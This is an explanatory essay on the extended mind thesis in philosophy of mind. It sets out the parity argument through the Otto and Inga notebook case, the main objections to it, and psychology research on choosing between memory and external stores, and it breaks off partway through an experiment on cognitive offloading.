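# Remembering and looking things up: the parity argument about where cognition ends

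## One fact, five ways to retrieve it

The extended mind is the thesis, in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science, that some of a person's thinking takes place partly outside the body, in the notebooks, devices and other people that the person relies on. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) gave the thesis its usual name and its best-known argument in *The extended mind*. They start from a rule that philosophers now call the parity principle: a part of the world counts as part of a cognitive process if it works as a process we would call cognitive if it were in the head. Memory is a natural test of the rule because people can often get the same fact either by remembering it or by looking it up.

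In Clark and Chalmers's own example, the fact is a street address. Inga hears from a friend about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York and decides to go. She recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, writing down what he learns and looking it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, reads in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Few people would deny that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto, like Inga, already believed it before he opened his notebook, which many people have denied.

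Three more people want to see the exhibition. Greta looks up the museum in the index of a guidebook she has just bought, Walter types its name into a search engine, and Sonia asks her husband, who knows the city well. Clark and Chalmers comment briefly on cases like these. If Otto were consulting a guidebook as a one-off, they would be much less inclined to say that he had believed the address all along. They also expect that the internet would not count as a store of beliefs for most users. But they see no reason in principle why one partner's memory could not do for the other what the notebook does for Otto, provided the two depend on each other to an unusual degree. A note in their preprint mentions a real couple of this sort. The basketball coach John Wooden rarely remembered names, and his wife Nell, who rarely forgot one, recognised people for him in the crowded lobbies at 36 national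 championships in a row.

The five cases can also be combined. In *Where is my mind?*, a review of a later book by Clark for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor imagines Inga asking Otto where the museum is, and Otto checking his notebook and telling her. Sonia's husband might do the same with his phone.

### Encoding, storage, cue and retrieval

Psychologists commonly divide memory into three stages. Encoding turns an experience into a lasting record, storage keeps the record over time, and retrieval brings it back into use. Otto has trouble with all three. Weiskopf writes in *Patrolling the Mind's Boundaries* that he cannot encode, retain or recall new information. The notebook stands in at each stage, with writing for encoding, paper for storage and reading for retrieval. But Otto still has to remember that he owns a notebook and how to read it, and he has to keep the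 address in mind long enough to act on it.

A cue is the information a search starts from. Cues make a large difference to what people can recall. Farkas, in *Two versions of the extended mind thesis*, describes someone who knows the fifth line of a poem but can recall it only by reciting the first four. Indexes and search engines need cues too, though of a different kind. Greta can't use her index unless she knows the museum's name.

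The same terms describe all five people. Four of them use an external store, meaning anything outside a person's brain that they retrieve information from.

| Person | Where the address is | Who put it there | Cue | How the person gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inga | Her own brain | Inga | The thought of the museum | Thinks for a moment |
| Otto | His notebook | Otto | The thought of the museum | Finds the page and reads |
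| Greta | A guidebook | The guidebook's authors | The museum's name, in alphabetical order | Finds the index entry, turns to the page and reads |
| Walter | The web | Whoever wrote the web page | The words he types | Reads the results |
| Sonia | Her husband's brain | Her husband | A spoken question | Listens to the answer |

Only Inga and Otto put the address into the store themselves. But in every row, the person chooses a store, searches it, gets a result, and trusts the result enough to use it. Inga does this so fast that she may not notice the separate steps.

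### Standing and occurrent beliefs

A person has far more beliefs than she can think about at once. Philosophers call a belief occurrent while the person has it in mind and standing while she does not. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. Her belief may be occurrent while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, but it is standing for most of the day. Many philosophers and psychologists think of beliefs as mental representations. On this view, a standing belief is a stored representation that becomes occurrent when it enters working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person is currently thinking about.

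People also have tacit beliefs, which they have never considered but would agree to at once. The encyclopedia's example is that Ronald McDonald was not the president of the United States. Nobody needs to store that, because it follows easily from other things people believe. But nobody can work out a street address like 53rd Street from general knowledge, so somebody has to have stored it somewhere. This makes an address a good test of whether the place of storage matters.

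By the time they set off, all five people have the occurrent belief that the museum is on 53rd Street. The disagreement is about what they believed a minute earlier. Clark and Chalmers reject the idea that Otto, before opening his notebook, believed only that it contained the address, and came to believe something about the museum when he read it. They find this description needlessly complicated because it adds a term about the notebook to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does. That description seems exactly right for Greta, who had no idea where the museum was but believed that her guidebook contained the address.

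To show how much they are claiming, Clark and Chalmers add Twin Otto, a physical duplicate of Otto from the skin inwards who some time ago wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. If the notebooks hold the two men's beliefs, then the men believe different things even while both notebooks are shut and nothing inside their bodies differs. As evidence, Clark and Chalmers note that Otto walks to 53rd Street and Twin Otto to 51st. Gertler replies in *The Narrow Mind* that each man must read his notebook before he walks anywhere, and by then they do differ on the inside, because each has a different occurrent belief. That seems correct, so the different walks do not show, on their own, that the men's beliefs differed before they read their notebooks.

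### What a belief does

Clark and Chalmers need a way to tell whether the line in Otto's notebook is a belief, and functionalism gives them one. Functionalism is the theory that what makes something a mental state of a certain kind is what it does, whatever it is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* uses the example of a mousetrap, which can be a spring on a wooden base, glue, a box or poison, as long as it can catch or kill mice. A diamond, by contrast, has to be carbon, so a crystal of cubic zirconia isn't one even if it is just as hard and clear. Functionalists think beliefs are like mousetraps in this respect, so they would judge the line in Otto's notebook by what it does.

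A state's functional role is what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Evidence typically causes a belief, which then leads the person to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if the belief were true. She also relies on it when she reasons about other things. Inga's stored address fits this description well enough, since together with her wish to see the exhibition, it sends her to 53rd Street. The line in Otto's notebook, together with the same wish, sends him there too. According to a summary in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), if storing information for later use is memory's essential function, then anything with that function, in a suitable system, counts as a memory.

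The "if" matters because functionalism does not by itself settle which effects of a state belong to its role. Akagi (2009) imagines that pain, besides making people wince and want it to stop, always slightly warms the outer layer of the brain. Most people would still call a state pain if only the warming were missing. A functionalist therefore needs a principled way to separate effects that belong to the role from by-products. Memory raises the same problem. Farkas points out that if Inga learns that the museum has moved, she drops the old address and a number of related beliefs change with it. Otto has to cross out the old address, then check whether he has also written down anything about the museum café or the museum's distance from his apartment. Inga and Otto both fit a loose description of the role of belief, but a more detailed one that includes this automatic updating may exclude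 Otto.

### Two questions about looking things up

The museum case raises two questions. The first is whether opening the notebook, finding the page and reading it are part of Otto's thinking. The second is whether the line of handwriting was already one of his beliefs while the notebook was shut in his pocket. Akagi calls the claim that answers yes to the first question the hypothesis of extended cognition, and the claim that answers yes to the second the hypothesis of extended mentality. Akagi complains that people often confuse the two, even though Clark and Chalmers distinguished them.

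Clark and Chalmers treat extended thinking separately from extended belief. Their main example of an extended process involves no stored fact. Players of the computer game Tetris must fit falling shapes into gaps, and they can turn a shape either in their imagination or by pressing a button. Clark and Chalmers cite an estimate by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit, which is why Clark and Chalmers count the turning on the screen as part of the player's thinking. They concede that all this is compatible with every belief being a state of the brain, and they introduce Otto to support the further claim that some beliefs extend beyond it.

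Someone can accept the claim about processes and reject the claim about beliefs. They might hold that running a finger down the index was part of how Greta worked out where the museum is, just as searching her memory would have been. They would not have to say that she already believed the museum was at that address while the guidebook was still in its wrapper. The obvious objection, that she didn't know the address until she looked, therefore counts against extended belief but not against extended process.

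Mark Rowlands, a philosopher who defends the extended mind, takes this position about Otto himself. In *The Extended Mind* (2009), he argues that opening the notebook and turning it so that the sentence is in view is a cognitive part of remembering, because it changes the information from merely present to available. In *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive* (2009), he makes this change one of the conditions in a general test for cognitive processes. But he wants "no part" of the idea that the sentence is a belief. He also reads Clark and Chalmers as counting it among Otto's beliefs only while Otto is using it in the right way. Their claim is broader, because they say that Otto had the belief before he looked, and the question of belief is hardest and most worth asking when nobody is reading the notebook.

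Farkas also separates two claims, but she draws the line elsewhere. She takes from Clark the case of Diva, who loses the ability to do division through minor brain damage and regains it when doctors add a silicon circuit outside her head. Diva divides just as she did before, and only the location of some of the machinery has changed. Farkas thinks almost any theory of the mind could allow this. Otto's case differs because he doesn't retrieve the address the way Inga does, so the issue is whether a state that works in his roundabout way still counts as a belief. Farkas argues that location has little to do with this, since people who deny that Otto has the belief would very likely still deny it if he summoned an immaterial spirit and asked it for the address.

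### Three answers

On the extended view, some external stores and the processes of using them are parts of a person's cognition. On the embedded view, cognition depends heavily on external stores but stays inside the organism. On the narrow view, stored information is not part of the mind proper, even when it is stored in the brain.

Supporters of the extended and embedded views can agree about everything Otto does. Both can say that he would be lost without his notebook. Rowlands describes the difference as one between composition and dependence. On the extended view, using the notebook is part of Otto's remembering, whereas on the embedded view it is something his remembering needs in order to work. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended Cognition* (2019) describes the embedded view as more conservative. Rowlands himself holds the extended view about processes alone.

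The narrow view excludes even Inga's stored belief from the mind proper. Gertler holds that only occurrent states are mental without qualification, and that standing beliefs are mental only derivatively, through their power to become occurrent or to shape occurrent thought. In *Overextending the mind?*, Gertler (2007) agrees with Clark and Chalmers that the notebook plays a role relevantly similar to that of information in the brain, but concludes that neither belongs to the mind proper. The preprint of Clark and Chalmers's paper credits a related idea to Herbert Simon, who suggested treating a person's own memory as an external resource for the real inner processes to work on. Searching it, he wrote, is "not very different from search of the external environment". Clark and Chalmers liked that Simon treated inner and outer stores equally, but suspected that his version would leave a mind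 too small for most people's tastes.

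## The parity argument and the conclusions it can support

The parity argument depends on a likeness between Otto's notebook and Inga's memory, and also on a premise about Inga. Gertler rejects the premise about Inga, so she can agree with Clark and Chalmers about what the notebook does and still draw the opposite conclusion. The argument comes in two versions, one for processes and one for beliefs, and both are easier to judge as numbered steps.

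### Turning a shape in Tetris

The version for processes runs as follows:

1. If a part of the world works as a process that we would readily call cognitive if it went on in the head, then it is part of the cognitive process.
2. Turning a Tetris shape with the button works as a process that we would readily call cognitive if it went on in the head.
3. So the turning on the screen is part of the player's cognitive process.

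The first premise is the parity principle. To support the second, Clark and Chalmers compare three people who have to judge whether a shape will fit a gap. One rotates the shape in her imagination. Another can either do that or press a button that rotates it on a computer screen. A third, in an imagined future, has a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers take the implant's work to be cognitive. Since the computer performs the same sort of computation, they ask what justifies treating the button differently. The computer's location outside the skull can't justify it, because the dispute is about whether that location matters.

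Real Tetris players have the first two options. Turning a shape with the button takes 300 milliseconds, about 200 to select the button and about 100 for the turn itself. Turning it in the imagination takes more than three times as long, but speed alone doesn't make the button part of anyone's thinking. What players use it for matters more. Kirsh and Maglio call an action epistemic if it changes the world in a way that helps with a mental task such as recognition or search, as when a player turns a shape to find out whether it fits. An action is pragmatic if the person wants the change for its own sake, as when someone puts cement into a hole in a dam.

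Someone might still hesitate over the implant because it is an added gadget. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark therefore adds a Martian who naturally has the same equipment for rotating shapes quickly, and he expects everyone to agree that the Martian rotates them mentally.

Sam Coleman (2011), in *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends*, thinks the comparison is harder to set up than this. Turning a shape in the imagination is a conscious process, and a games console inside somebody's skull would not be thinking just because of where it was. Clark puts the future player's display on the retina, but that doesn't help, because a scratch on the retina isn't damage to the mind. Coleman repairs the example by moving the display into the visual cortex. If the display is itself the player's conscious image of the game, an ordinary screen is nothing like it. The two are alike if the display only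 causes the conscious image, since a screen also causes the player to see the game. So the argument has to treat the display as a cause of the conscious image and count that inner cause as cognitive.

The second premise does not assume much. Clark and Chalmers point out that people already call plenty of unconscious processing cognitive, including the processing behind language and memory retrieval. But someone who sees the implanted display as only a sophisticated screen in an unusual place will reject the premise, and the parity principle gives that person no reason to reconsider.

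### The notebook entry as a belief

Gertler sets out the version for beliefs in seven steps, of which these four matter most:

1. The entries in Otto's notebook play the same part in causing and explaining what he thinks and does as standing beliefs in his brain.
2. Standing beliefs in Otto's brain are mental states of his.
3. Anything that plays the same causal and explanatory role as one of a person's mental states is itself one of that person's mental states.
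4. So the entries in Otto's notebook are mental states of his.

In the remaining steps, Gertler adds that anything containing some of a person's mental states is part of that person's mind, which makes the notebook part of Otto's mind. This premise is harder to defend than the rest, because a skull also contains mental states, in an ordinary sense of "contains", and nobody thinks the skull is part of the mind. The argument about belief doesn't need this premise.

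The premise about Otto's notebook needs the most defence. Clark and Chalmers rest it on the claim that the rival explanation of Otto's walk is needlessly complicated. That explanation includes a belief about the notebook, which they call "one step too many". They think this adds as little as saying that Inga believed her memory contained the address.

Clark nicknames the longer explanation the "Otto 2-step" and calls it the most common response to the original paper. He replies that an Inga 2-step would be just as easy to construct, but nobody wants to explain her actions that way. Inga probably has no beliefs about her memory when she sets off. She just uses it, and Otto is so used to his notebook that he uses it the same way.

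Fodor objects in his London Review of Books essay that simplicity only helps us choose between theories that explain equally well. He thinks the shorter account explains less, because Otto goes through a process that Inga doesn't. Consulting the notebook is one of the causal steps between Otto's wanting to go to the museum and his getting there. If Inga also had to consult her memory, she would first have to remember that the address was in it, which would require consulting her memory again, and so on without end. Otto avoids this regress because he can simply remember that he has a notebook.

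The regress is a good reason not to describe Inga as consulting anything. It is a weaker objection to Clark, who agrees that she doesn't and thinks that Otto turns to his notebook automatically. But Otto's reaching for the notebook also needs an explanation. In his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), the book that Fodor was reviewing, Chalmers says the natural explanation is that Otto wanted to get to the museum, did not know where it was, and believed that the notebook contained the information. This is the Otto 2-step, and it serves a purpose here because it explains why Otto reaches for the notebook.

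Chalmers concludes that what we should say Otto believes depends on what we are trying to explain. To explain why he walked north, we can treat the notebook as an uninteresting constant and say he had the belief all along. To explain why he reached for the notebook, it is natural to say he lacked the belief. Chalmers compares this to a Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. He finds something similar in ordinary memory. If someone has to think before answering that 7 times 8 is 56, we may explain the pause by saying she didn't know the answer, and then explain her full marks by saying she knew all her times tables.

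This position is sensible but much weaker than the original. It gives a reason to treat the entry as a belief when we explain Otto's travels, but not when we explain the minute he spends looking up the address, which is when he and Inga differ.

### The differences that Clark and Chalmers call shallow

In the same foreword, Chalmers says that parity creates a presumption. If a state plays the same causal role as a mental state, we should presume that it is mental until someone finds a relevant difference, and being outside the head doesn't count as one. In the original paper, Clark and Chalmers consider four possible differences and dismiss them all as shallow.

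One objection is that Otto's notebook is less reliable than Inga's memory. Somebody could take the notebook away, while her memory seems safer. Clark and Chalmers reply that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, or she could have too much to drink, and the mere possibility doesn't deprive her of her belief. This reply succeeds, because both stores can fail and they differ only in degree. Clark discusses a sharper version of the objection from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. Sterelny argues that the parts of a body have evolved to send one another trustworthy signals, but a notebook lies in a space that its owner shares with other people, some of whom may want to deceive him. People therefore check what they perceive in ways they don't check signals between parts of their own brains. Clark accepts the danger but denies that people check everything they perceive. Viewers of a film clip often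 fail to notice major changes to the scene, and stage magicians depend on the same weakness. That seems enough to answer the objection in Otto's case, since he is described as trusting his notebook without checking it.

Temporary disconnection is a harder case. Otto showers without his notebook and can't read it in the dark, so his belief about the museum might seem to come and go. Clark and Chalmers answer that Inga doesn't lose her beliefs when she is asleep or drunk, as long as the information is available when she needs it. The comparison is imperfect because Inga can't act on any of her beliefs while asleep, whereas Otto is awake in the shower and still couldn't tell a friend where the museum is. A closer parallel would be a name that Inga can't recall at a party but remembers on the way home. Most people would say that she knew it all along, so the reply works for short and infrequent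 gaps. Clark and Chalmers admit that there might be a problem if the notebook were often missing when Otto needed it.

Another possible difference is bandwidth, the amount of information that a connection can carry in a given time. Inga's memory may have a much richer connection to the rest of her thinking than Otto's notebook has to his. Clark and Chalmers introduce Inga's friend Lucy, whose biological memory has only a low-bandwidth connection to the rest of her mind because of unusual biology or a past misadventure. Lucy may be less efficient than Inga, but she surely believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers would hesitate to say so only if she had to struggle for the address with mixed results, or needed a psychotherapist's help to retrieve it. Lucy's case shows that slow retrieval doesn't rule out belief. But a narrow connection might have other effects, for instance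 on how quickly a correction to one belief reaches the others, and her case doesn't address those.

The difference that has caused the most trouble is that Otto has to perceive the address. Clark and Chalmers replied that calling this perception begs the question, because if Otto and his notebook form a single system, information passing from page to brain stays inside that system, and reading is more like introspection. They also argued that the Terminator, the cyborg in the Arnold Schwarzenegger film, has real memories even though they appear as a display in his visual field.

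Chalmers has since backed away from the first reply. In the foreword he calls it "surely too quick", and in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness* he admits that it was "something of a stretch", because Otto clearly sees his notebook. Clark defends it for longer. When the philosopher Martin Davies suggested to him that Otto, unlike Inga, could misread an entry, Clark answered that a disturbance during retrieval could make Inga misremember. That shows that retrieval can go wrong in both cases, but it doesn't show that Otto isn't perceiving. Ron Chrisley pointed out to Clark that children never meet their own memory as an object in the world, whereas Otto first met his notebook as one. Clark replies that a baby may see its own hand as an object before it can control it, and the hand is part of the baby from the start. This seems right, and it means that a store's history can't exclude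 it from the mind.

The Terminator shows that a memory can look like something seen, but his display comes from inside him, and he doesn't have to take anything out of his pocket or find the right page. An opponent can also insist, as Chalmers concedes, that if the Terminator has to read the information, he didn't believe it beforehand. In the other three replies, the drunk Inga, the sleeping Inga and Lucy also keep the address inside their bodies. The four cases show that a belief can be unreliable, temporarily out of reach, slow to retrieve or visual in appearance, but none of them shows that a person can believe something she has to find with her hands and read with her eyes.

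Chalmers now thinks the best objection is that perception is where the world affects the mind and action is where the mind affects the world, so whatever comes before perception or after action is not mental. This would explain why people react so differently to Otto and to Diva, whose silicon circuit is also outside her head but exchanges signals with her brain directly. In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers revises the extended mind thesis in response. He says the interesting claim is that external things can be parts of a person's mind in virtue of the person's sensing them and acting on them. He doesn't regard the objection as decisive. He prefers to reject the proposed boundary, even though that requires some revision to common sense, because entries in a notebook can explain much of a person's behaviour much as beliefs do. They can't explain all of it that way,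 as his own question about Otto's hand showed.

### Which way to move the boundary

Suppose that all four replies succeed anyway. It still wouldn't follow that Otto's mind extends into his notebook. What follows is that these four claims can't all be true:

- Inga's stored address is one of her mental states.
- The line in Otto's notebook is not one of his.
- The line plays the same role for Otto as the stored address plays for Inga.
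- If two states play the same role, either both are mental or neither is, wherever they are.

Clark and Chalmers accept parity and conclude that the line in the notebook is mental. Gertler also accepts parity but concludes that Inga's stored address isn't mental. Fodor denies parity because he thinks the notebook and the memory play different roles. He is also inclined to say that mental states are internal by definition, but he admits that this begs the question.

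Simon had drawn a narrow boundary years before Otto appeared, and for a different reason. His chapter *The Psychology of Thinking* begins with an ant walking home across a beach. Its path twists because of the pebbles and slopes in the way, so even a simple ant can leave a complicated track. Simon proposes that people, too, are fairly simple systems whose behaviour looks complicated because their surroundings are. People carry enormous amounts of information in their heads, which is an obvious difficulty for this view, so Simon treats memory "less as part of the organism than as part of the environment". He also compares long-term memory to an indexed library and to a second environment that we search when we think.

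Simon's boundary puts both Inga's stored address and Otto's notebook outside the thinker. He moved memory into the environment to protect his hypothesis that the thinker is simple, which he describes as hedging his bets, and not to show that memories aren't mental. A psychologist can draw the line where Simon does, to separate the effects of people's basic machinery from the effects of what they have learned, and still say that Inga believes the museum is on 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers complain in their footnote that Simon's mind would be too small, but this is an objection to the stronger claim that memories aren't mental, which he didn't need.

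### Gertler's case for a narrow mind

Gertler does make the stronger claim. *The Narrow Mind* treats the argument about Otto as a reductio: its premises together lead to an unacceptable conclusion, so one of them must be false. Gertler rejects the premise that standing beliefs are mental states in the sense that matters to the self.

Part of the case builds on Gertler's point that Otto and Twin Otto must read their notebooks before they walk anywhere. If Twin Otto misread his own handwriting and took 51st Street for 53rd, he would walk to 53rd Street just as Otto does. Gertler concludes that once we know what each man has in mind, the notebook adds nothing to the explanation of his action. This conclusion seems hasty, because although the occurrent belief is closer to the action, we may also want to know why it was a belief about 53rd Street rather than 51st, and for that we need the stored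 record. Stored beliefs may also affect behaviour without becoming occurrent. A driver who takes her usual route home while thinking about something else seems to rely on knowledge that never comes to mind. Gertler allows that there may be independent grounds for thinking that stored beliefs can cause behaviour directly, but warns that this view has odd results. If Otto programmed a robot with the contents of his notebook, the robot's movements would seem to count as Otto's behaviour.

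Gertler also imagines Elsa, whose occurrent beliefs come from an evil demon that controls her thoughts. The demon is always there, Elsa gets its messages without effort, she can't help believing them, and she once agreed to the arrangement. The demon therefore appears to pass Clark and Chalmers's tests. Yet when Elsa wonders whether something outside her controls her thoughts, she seems to be wondering about this demon. The example is less like Otto's than it looks, because Elsa never consults the demon when she needs a fact. The demon also gives her beliefs on a whim, so it need not store anything she could be said to believe beforehand.

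A third case is harder to answer. Otto and his twin Ingo, who both have Alzheimer's disease, share one notebook. Each trusts the other's entries as much as his own, and neither can tell who wrote what. If the entries are beliefs, each one belongs to both twins. This conflicts with the common idea that each of us has special access to our own mental states. Clark answers that such access may be an accident of biology. If scientists found a way to give one person access to another's stored memories, the memories would still belong to the person who had them. His answer is plausible for stored memories but far less plausible for conscious thoughts, and Gertler can take this as a sign that occurrent states are special.

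The main problem with the narrow view concerns the self. Clark and Chalmers object that it would reduce a person to a bundle of occurrent states, with little psychological continuity over time. Gertler replies with an analogy to a car factory. The cars belong together because they come from the same factory, though the factory isn't one of the cars. In the same way, a person's occurrent states can belong together because they come from the same lasting organism and its stored information. This explains what unites the states, but it still places everything Inga knows outside her mind, except what she has in mind at the moment. Clark says that excluding this knowledge cuts a person off from the memories and beliefs that guide what she does, and many people will agree with him. The extended view has its own problem, cognitive bloat, which is the worry that the mind will spread over far too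 much of the world. The parity argument alone doesn't establish which problem is worse.

### An internalist parity principle

Coleman turns this into an objection to the whole argument. Under Clark and Chalmers's principle, we judge an outer process by what we would say about it if it were in the head. Coleman offers an internalist parity principle, under which we judge a process in the head by what we would say about it if it went on in the world. If we would readily refuse to call it cognitive there, it isn't part of the cognitive process. We don't normally regard information stored in the environment as mental, so on this principle Inga's stored address isn't mental either. Conscious experience still counts as mental, because Coleman thinks we would regard it as mental even if it somehow took place outside the body.

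Clark presents his principle as a way to correct the prejudice that only biological processes can be mental, and Coleman's version could likewise claim to correct the assumption that whatever goes on in the skull must be mental. Coleman argues that nobody could choose between the two principles without having already decided whether the mind can extend, and that Clark and Chalmers therefore beg the question by using theirs. Fodor had similarly complained that what people think of the parity principle depends on what they already think of the extended mind.

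The charge is right about the principle on its own. Apart from the wording about what we would readily say, Clark and Chalmers's principle is that if a process counts as cognitive inside the head, it counts outside too. Coleman's is that if it doesn't count outside, it doesn't count inside. These are the same claim because each is the contrapositive of the other, as "if it is a dog, it is an animal" is of "if it isn't an animal, it isn't a dog". The two sides reach opposite conclusions only because Clark and Chalmers add the premise that Inga's memory is mental, while the internalist adds the premise that the notebook isn't.

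So the argument is circular only if Clark and Chalmers aren't entitled to assume that Inga believed the address beforehand. They can fairly assume this against most of their opponents, because most people who deny that Otto believed the address beforehand are sure that Inga did. But Gertler doesn't accept the assumption, and the argument gives no reason to accept it.

The internalist's starting point also needs support that doesn't depend on location. Otto has to read his notebook, and its entries don't update themselves. Neither is true of Inga's memory, so these differences are reasons to deny parity between the two cases, not to exclude both from the mind. A reason to exclude both would have to apply to both, and the obvious one is that neither the line on the page nor the stored address is conscious. Coleman suggests this kind of reason on the internalist's behalf, without endorsing it.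 The internalist principle therefore adds little to the argument unless one already suspects, as Gertler does, that only conscious states are properly mental. Coleman also says that the argument forces a choice between a radically wide mind and a radically narrow one, but it does so only if the notebook and the memory play the same role.

### How alike the roles must be

People who deny parity usually point to some feature of Inga's memory that Otto's notebook lacks. For Fodor, that feature is underived content, which he takes to be the mark of the mental. Inga's memory is about the museum without anyone having to interpret it, whereas the words in the notebook are about the museum only because of what Otto meant when he wrote them. The philosophers Adams and Aizawa argue similarly. Clark replies that when someone solves a problem by picturing two overlapping circles, the overlap stands for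 shared members only by convention, yet the picturing is surely thinking. He adds the example of Martians who store images of printed words in their heads and read them later. These examples show that conventional symbols can take part in thought. Clark concedes that it is "a harder question" whether such a symbol can be a belief while nobody is reading it. But Adams and Aizawa also concede that it is unclear how far every cognitive state must involve underived content.

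Other critics cite the finding from experimental psychology that people who memorise a list tend to recall the beginning and end better than the middle. There is no reason to expect this of someone who reads the list from a notebook. Michael Wheeler (2011), in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, argues that such differences refute extension only if the parity principle is misread. We apply the principle by imagining that a process now outside the head goes on inside it, with exactly the same function, and asking whether it would count as cognitive. The process may be quite unlike anything in an actual brain. The misreading is to first find out in detail how the human brain works and then check whether anything outside matches it.

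A good reason not to take the human brain as the standard for memory is that a creature that recalled the middle of a list as well as the ends would still have a memory. Chalmers calls the opposite view an implausible human chauvinism. But some differences must matter. Wheeler says that a mechanism that couldn't store and retrieve information in a context-sensitive way wouldn't be memory, wherever it was. He therefore thinks that parity needs a scientific theory of what makes something part of a cognitive system, one that doesn't mention location. With such a theory, we could check whether cognition occurs only in the brain or in the rest of the world too. According to *The What And Where Of Mental States*, parity is sometimes called the "fair treatment principle", which suits this reading well.

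Clark agrees that parity calls for equal treatment, but he would rather rely on our ordinary sense of what counts as thinking and what counts as, say, digestion. He doubts that a theory of the kind Wheeler wants is possible, because the inner workings of the mind may be too varied to share even a family resemblance. Wheeler replies that cognitive science has found plenty of variety, but not that much. He also doubts that ordinary intuition is neutral about where cognition is located. If a protester had stolen the plans of Heathrow's Terminal 5, people might have been outraged or pleased, but nobody would have wondered where part of the architect's mind had gone. Wheeler seems to be right here, because a test meant to free people from a bias can't rely on intuitions that contain it.

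His solution creates a problem for the parity argument, however. In *Cognitive extension*, Sven Walter (2010) argues that the parity argument can't be made without an independent mark of the cognitive, and is unnecessary with one, since we could apply the mark directly to Otto and his notebook. Wheeler's paper doesn't supply such a mark. Rowlands's condition that a cognitive process must make information available is part of one, but it makes Otto's looking things up a cognitive process without making his notebook entries beliefs. A more demanding theory might require a memory to revise itself when its owner learns something new, and Otto's notebook would then fail unless he revised it by hand.

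## Choosing between memory and an external store

Whether a notebook plays the same role as a memory depends partly on how people come to use one or the other. Otto has little choice, but most people have more. If Inga can't recall the museum's address straight away, she can keep trying or take out her phone. To choose well, she needs some idea of whether the address is in her memory at all, whether she could find it online, and how much time and effort each would take. Psychologists have studied these judgements, and Clark has used some research on the choice to argue that the brain gives no special status to what it stores itself.

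### The feeling of knowing and the feeling of findability

The feeling of knowing is a person's sense that an answer is in her memory even though she can't yet recall it. It is a form of metacognition, which covers people's judgements about their own knowledge and memory. Such feelings are often accurate. Callaway, Griffiths and colleagues propose in *Optimal Metacognitive Control of Memory Recall* that these feelings help people decide where to focus their efforts at recall. A person trying to remember a name has a reason to keep trying if she feels close to it and can stop early if she feels nothing.

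People have a similar feeling about external stores. Risko, Ferguson and McLean (2016), in *On retrieving information from external knowledge stores*, call people's sense of how easily they could find an answer online the feeling of findability. They found that it is related to how long people actually take to find the answer, but not to the feeling of knowing. Inga might be certain that she once knew the name of a café near the museum but doubt that any website still lists it. She might also have no idea what the capital of Burkina Faso is but be certain that she could find out in seconds. If the feeling of findability were only a general impression that a question is easy, it should rise and fall with the feeling of knowing. It doesn't, so people seem to have learned something about the web itself. Sidiropoulou and Metallidou (2023) similarly suggest that the feeling of findability is an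 adaptation to the medium.

The feeling of knowing complicates Clark's reply to the Otto 2-step, which was that Inga just uses her memory without having beliefs about it. That is plausible when the address comes to her at once. When it doesn't, her feeling that she knows it is a judgement about her own memory, and it helps explain why she keeps trying to remember instead of reaching for her phone. So people sometimes take an extra step with their own memories, which makes Otto's look less unusual.

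People judge their own performance more accurately, however, when they rely on memory alone than when they also use an external store. Risko, Gaspar and colleagues (2017), in *Metacognitive Monitoring of Internal and External Storage and Retrieval*, found this when they asked people to remember series of letters, either unaided or with pencil and paper. Risko, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed metacognition*, found much the same with general knowledge questions and the internet. Their 194 participants were more overconfident when they used the internet, and their confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right, especially when they had to predict their performance. A person choosing between memory and the web has to make that kind of prediction, and she can predict how well she will do from memory more accurately than how well she will do with the web's help.

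### Saying "I don't know" when the internet is available

Ferguson, McLean and Risko tested whether internet access changes what people are willing to say they know. They asked about 100 people general knowledge questions, such as the capital of France, according to Neuroscience News' *Internet Access Makes Us Less Willing to Rely on Knowledge*. People who thought they knew the answer gave it. According to Risko in *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions*, those who said they didn't know had to look the answer up if they had internet access, and otherwise went on to the next question.

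People with access to an external store were about 5 per cent more likely to say that they didn't know. They gave fewer correct answers from memory, but a larger share of the answers they gave were right. Access also changed the feeling of knowing, and in some contexts people with access felt that they knew less. This change in feeling accounted for only part of their reluctance to answer.

People probably weren't saying "I don't know" to save time, because they said it more often when it meant they had to search for the answer than when it took them straight to the next question. Risko's team suggests that finding out the right answer is rewarding, which may make people less willing to offer one that might be wrong. They also suggest that a wrong answer becomes less acceptable when the right one is so easy to get.

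### Confidence and the decision to save

People also choose between stores earlier, when they decide what to write down. Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019), in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, studied both this decision and the later decision to use the saved information. Cognitive offloading means using the body or the environment to reduce the mental work a task requires. In the first of four experiments, 27 people learned 120 pairs of words in three lists of 40. Half the pairs were easy because the two words were related. After seeing each pair, people could save it on the computer, up to 20 per list.

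In the test, people saw the first word of a pair and had to type the second. A correct answer earned 20 points and a wrong one lost 20. On half the trials, they could also give up 3 points for help. If they had saved the pair, the computer showed them the first two letters of the missing word. If they hadn't, they lost the 3 points and got no help.

The scoring determines when help was worth buying. Let *p* be the chance of recalling the word unaided, and *h* the amount by which the hint raises that chance. The expected score without help is 20*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 40*p* − 20. With help it is 40(*p* + *h*) − 20 − 3. The difference is 40*h* − 3, so buying help raises the expected score if *h* is greater than 0.075. This difference doesn't depend on *p*, so low confidence isn't by itself a reason to buy help. It becomes one if people think a hint adds more when their memory is weaker.

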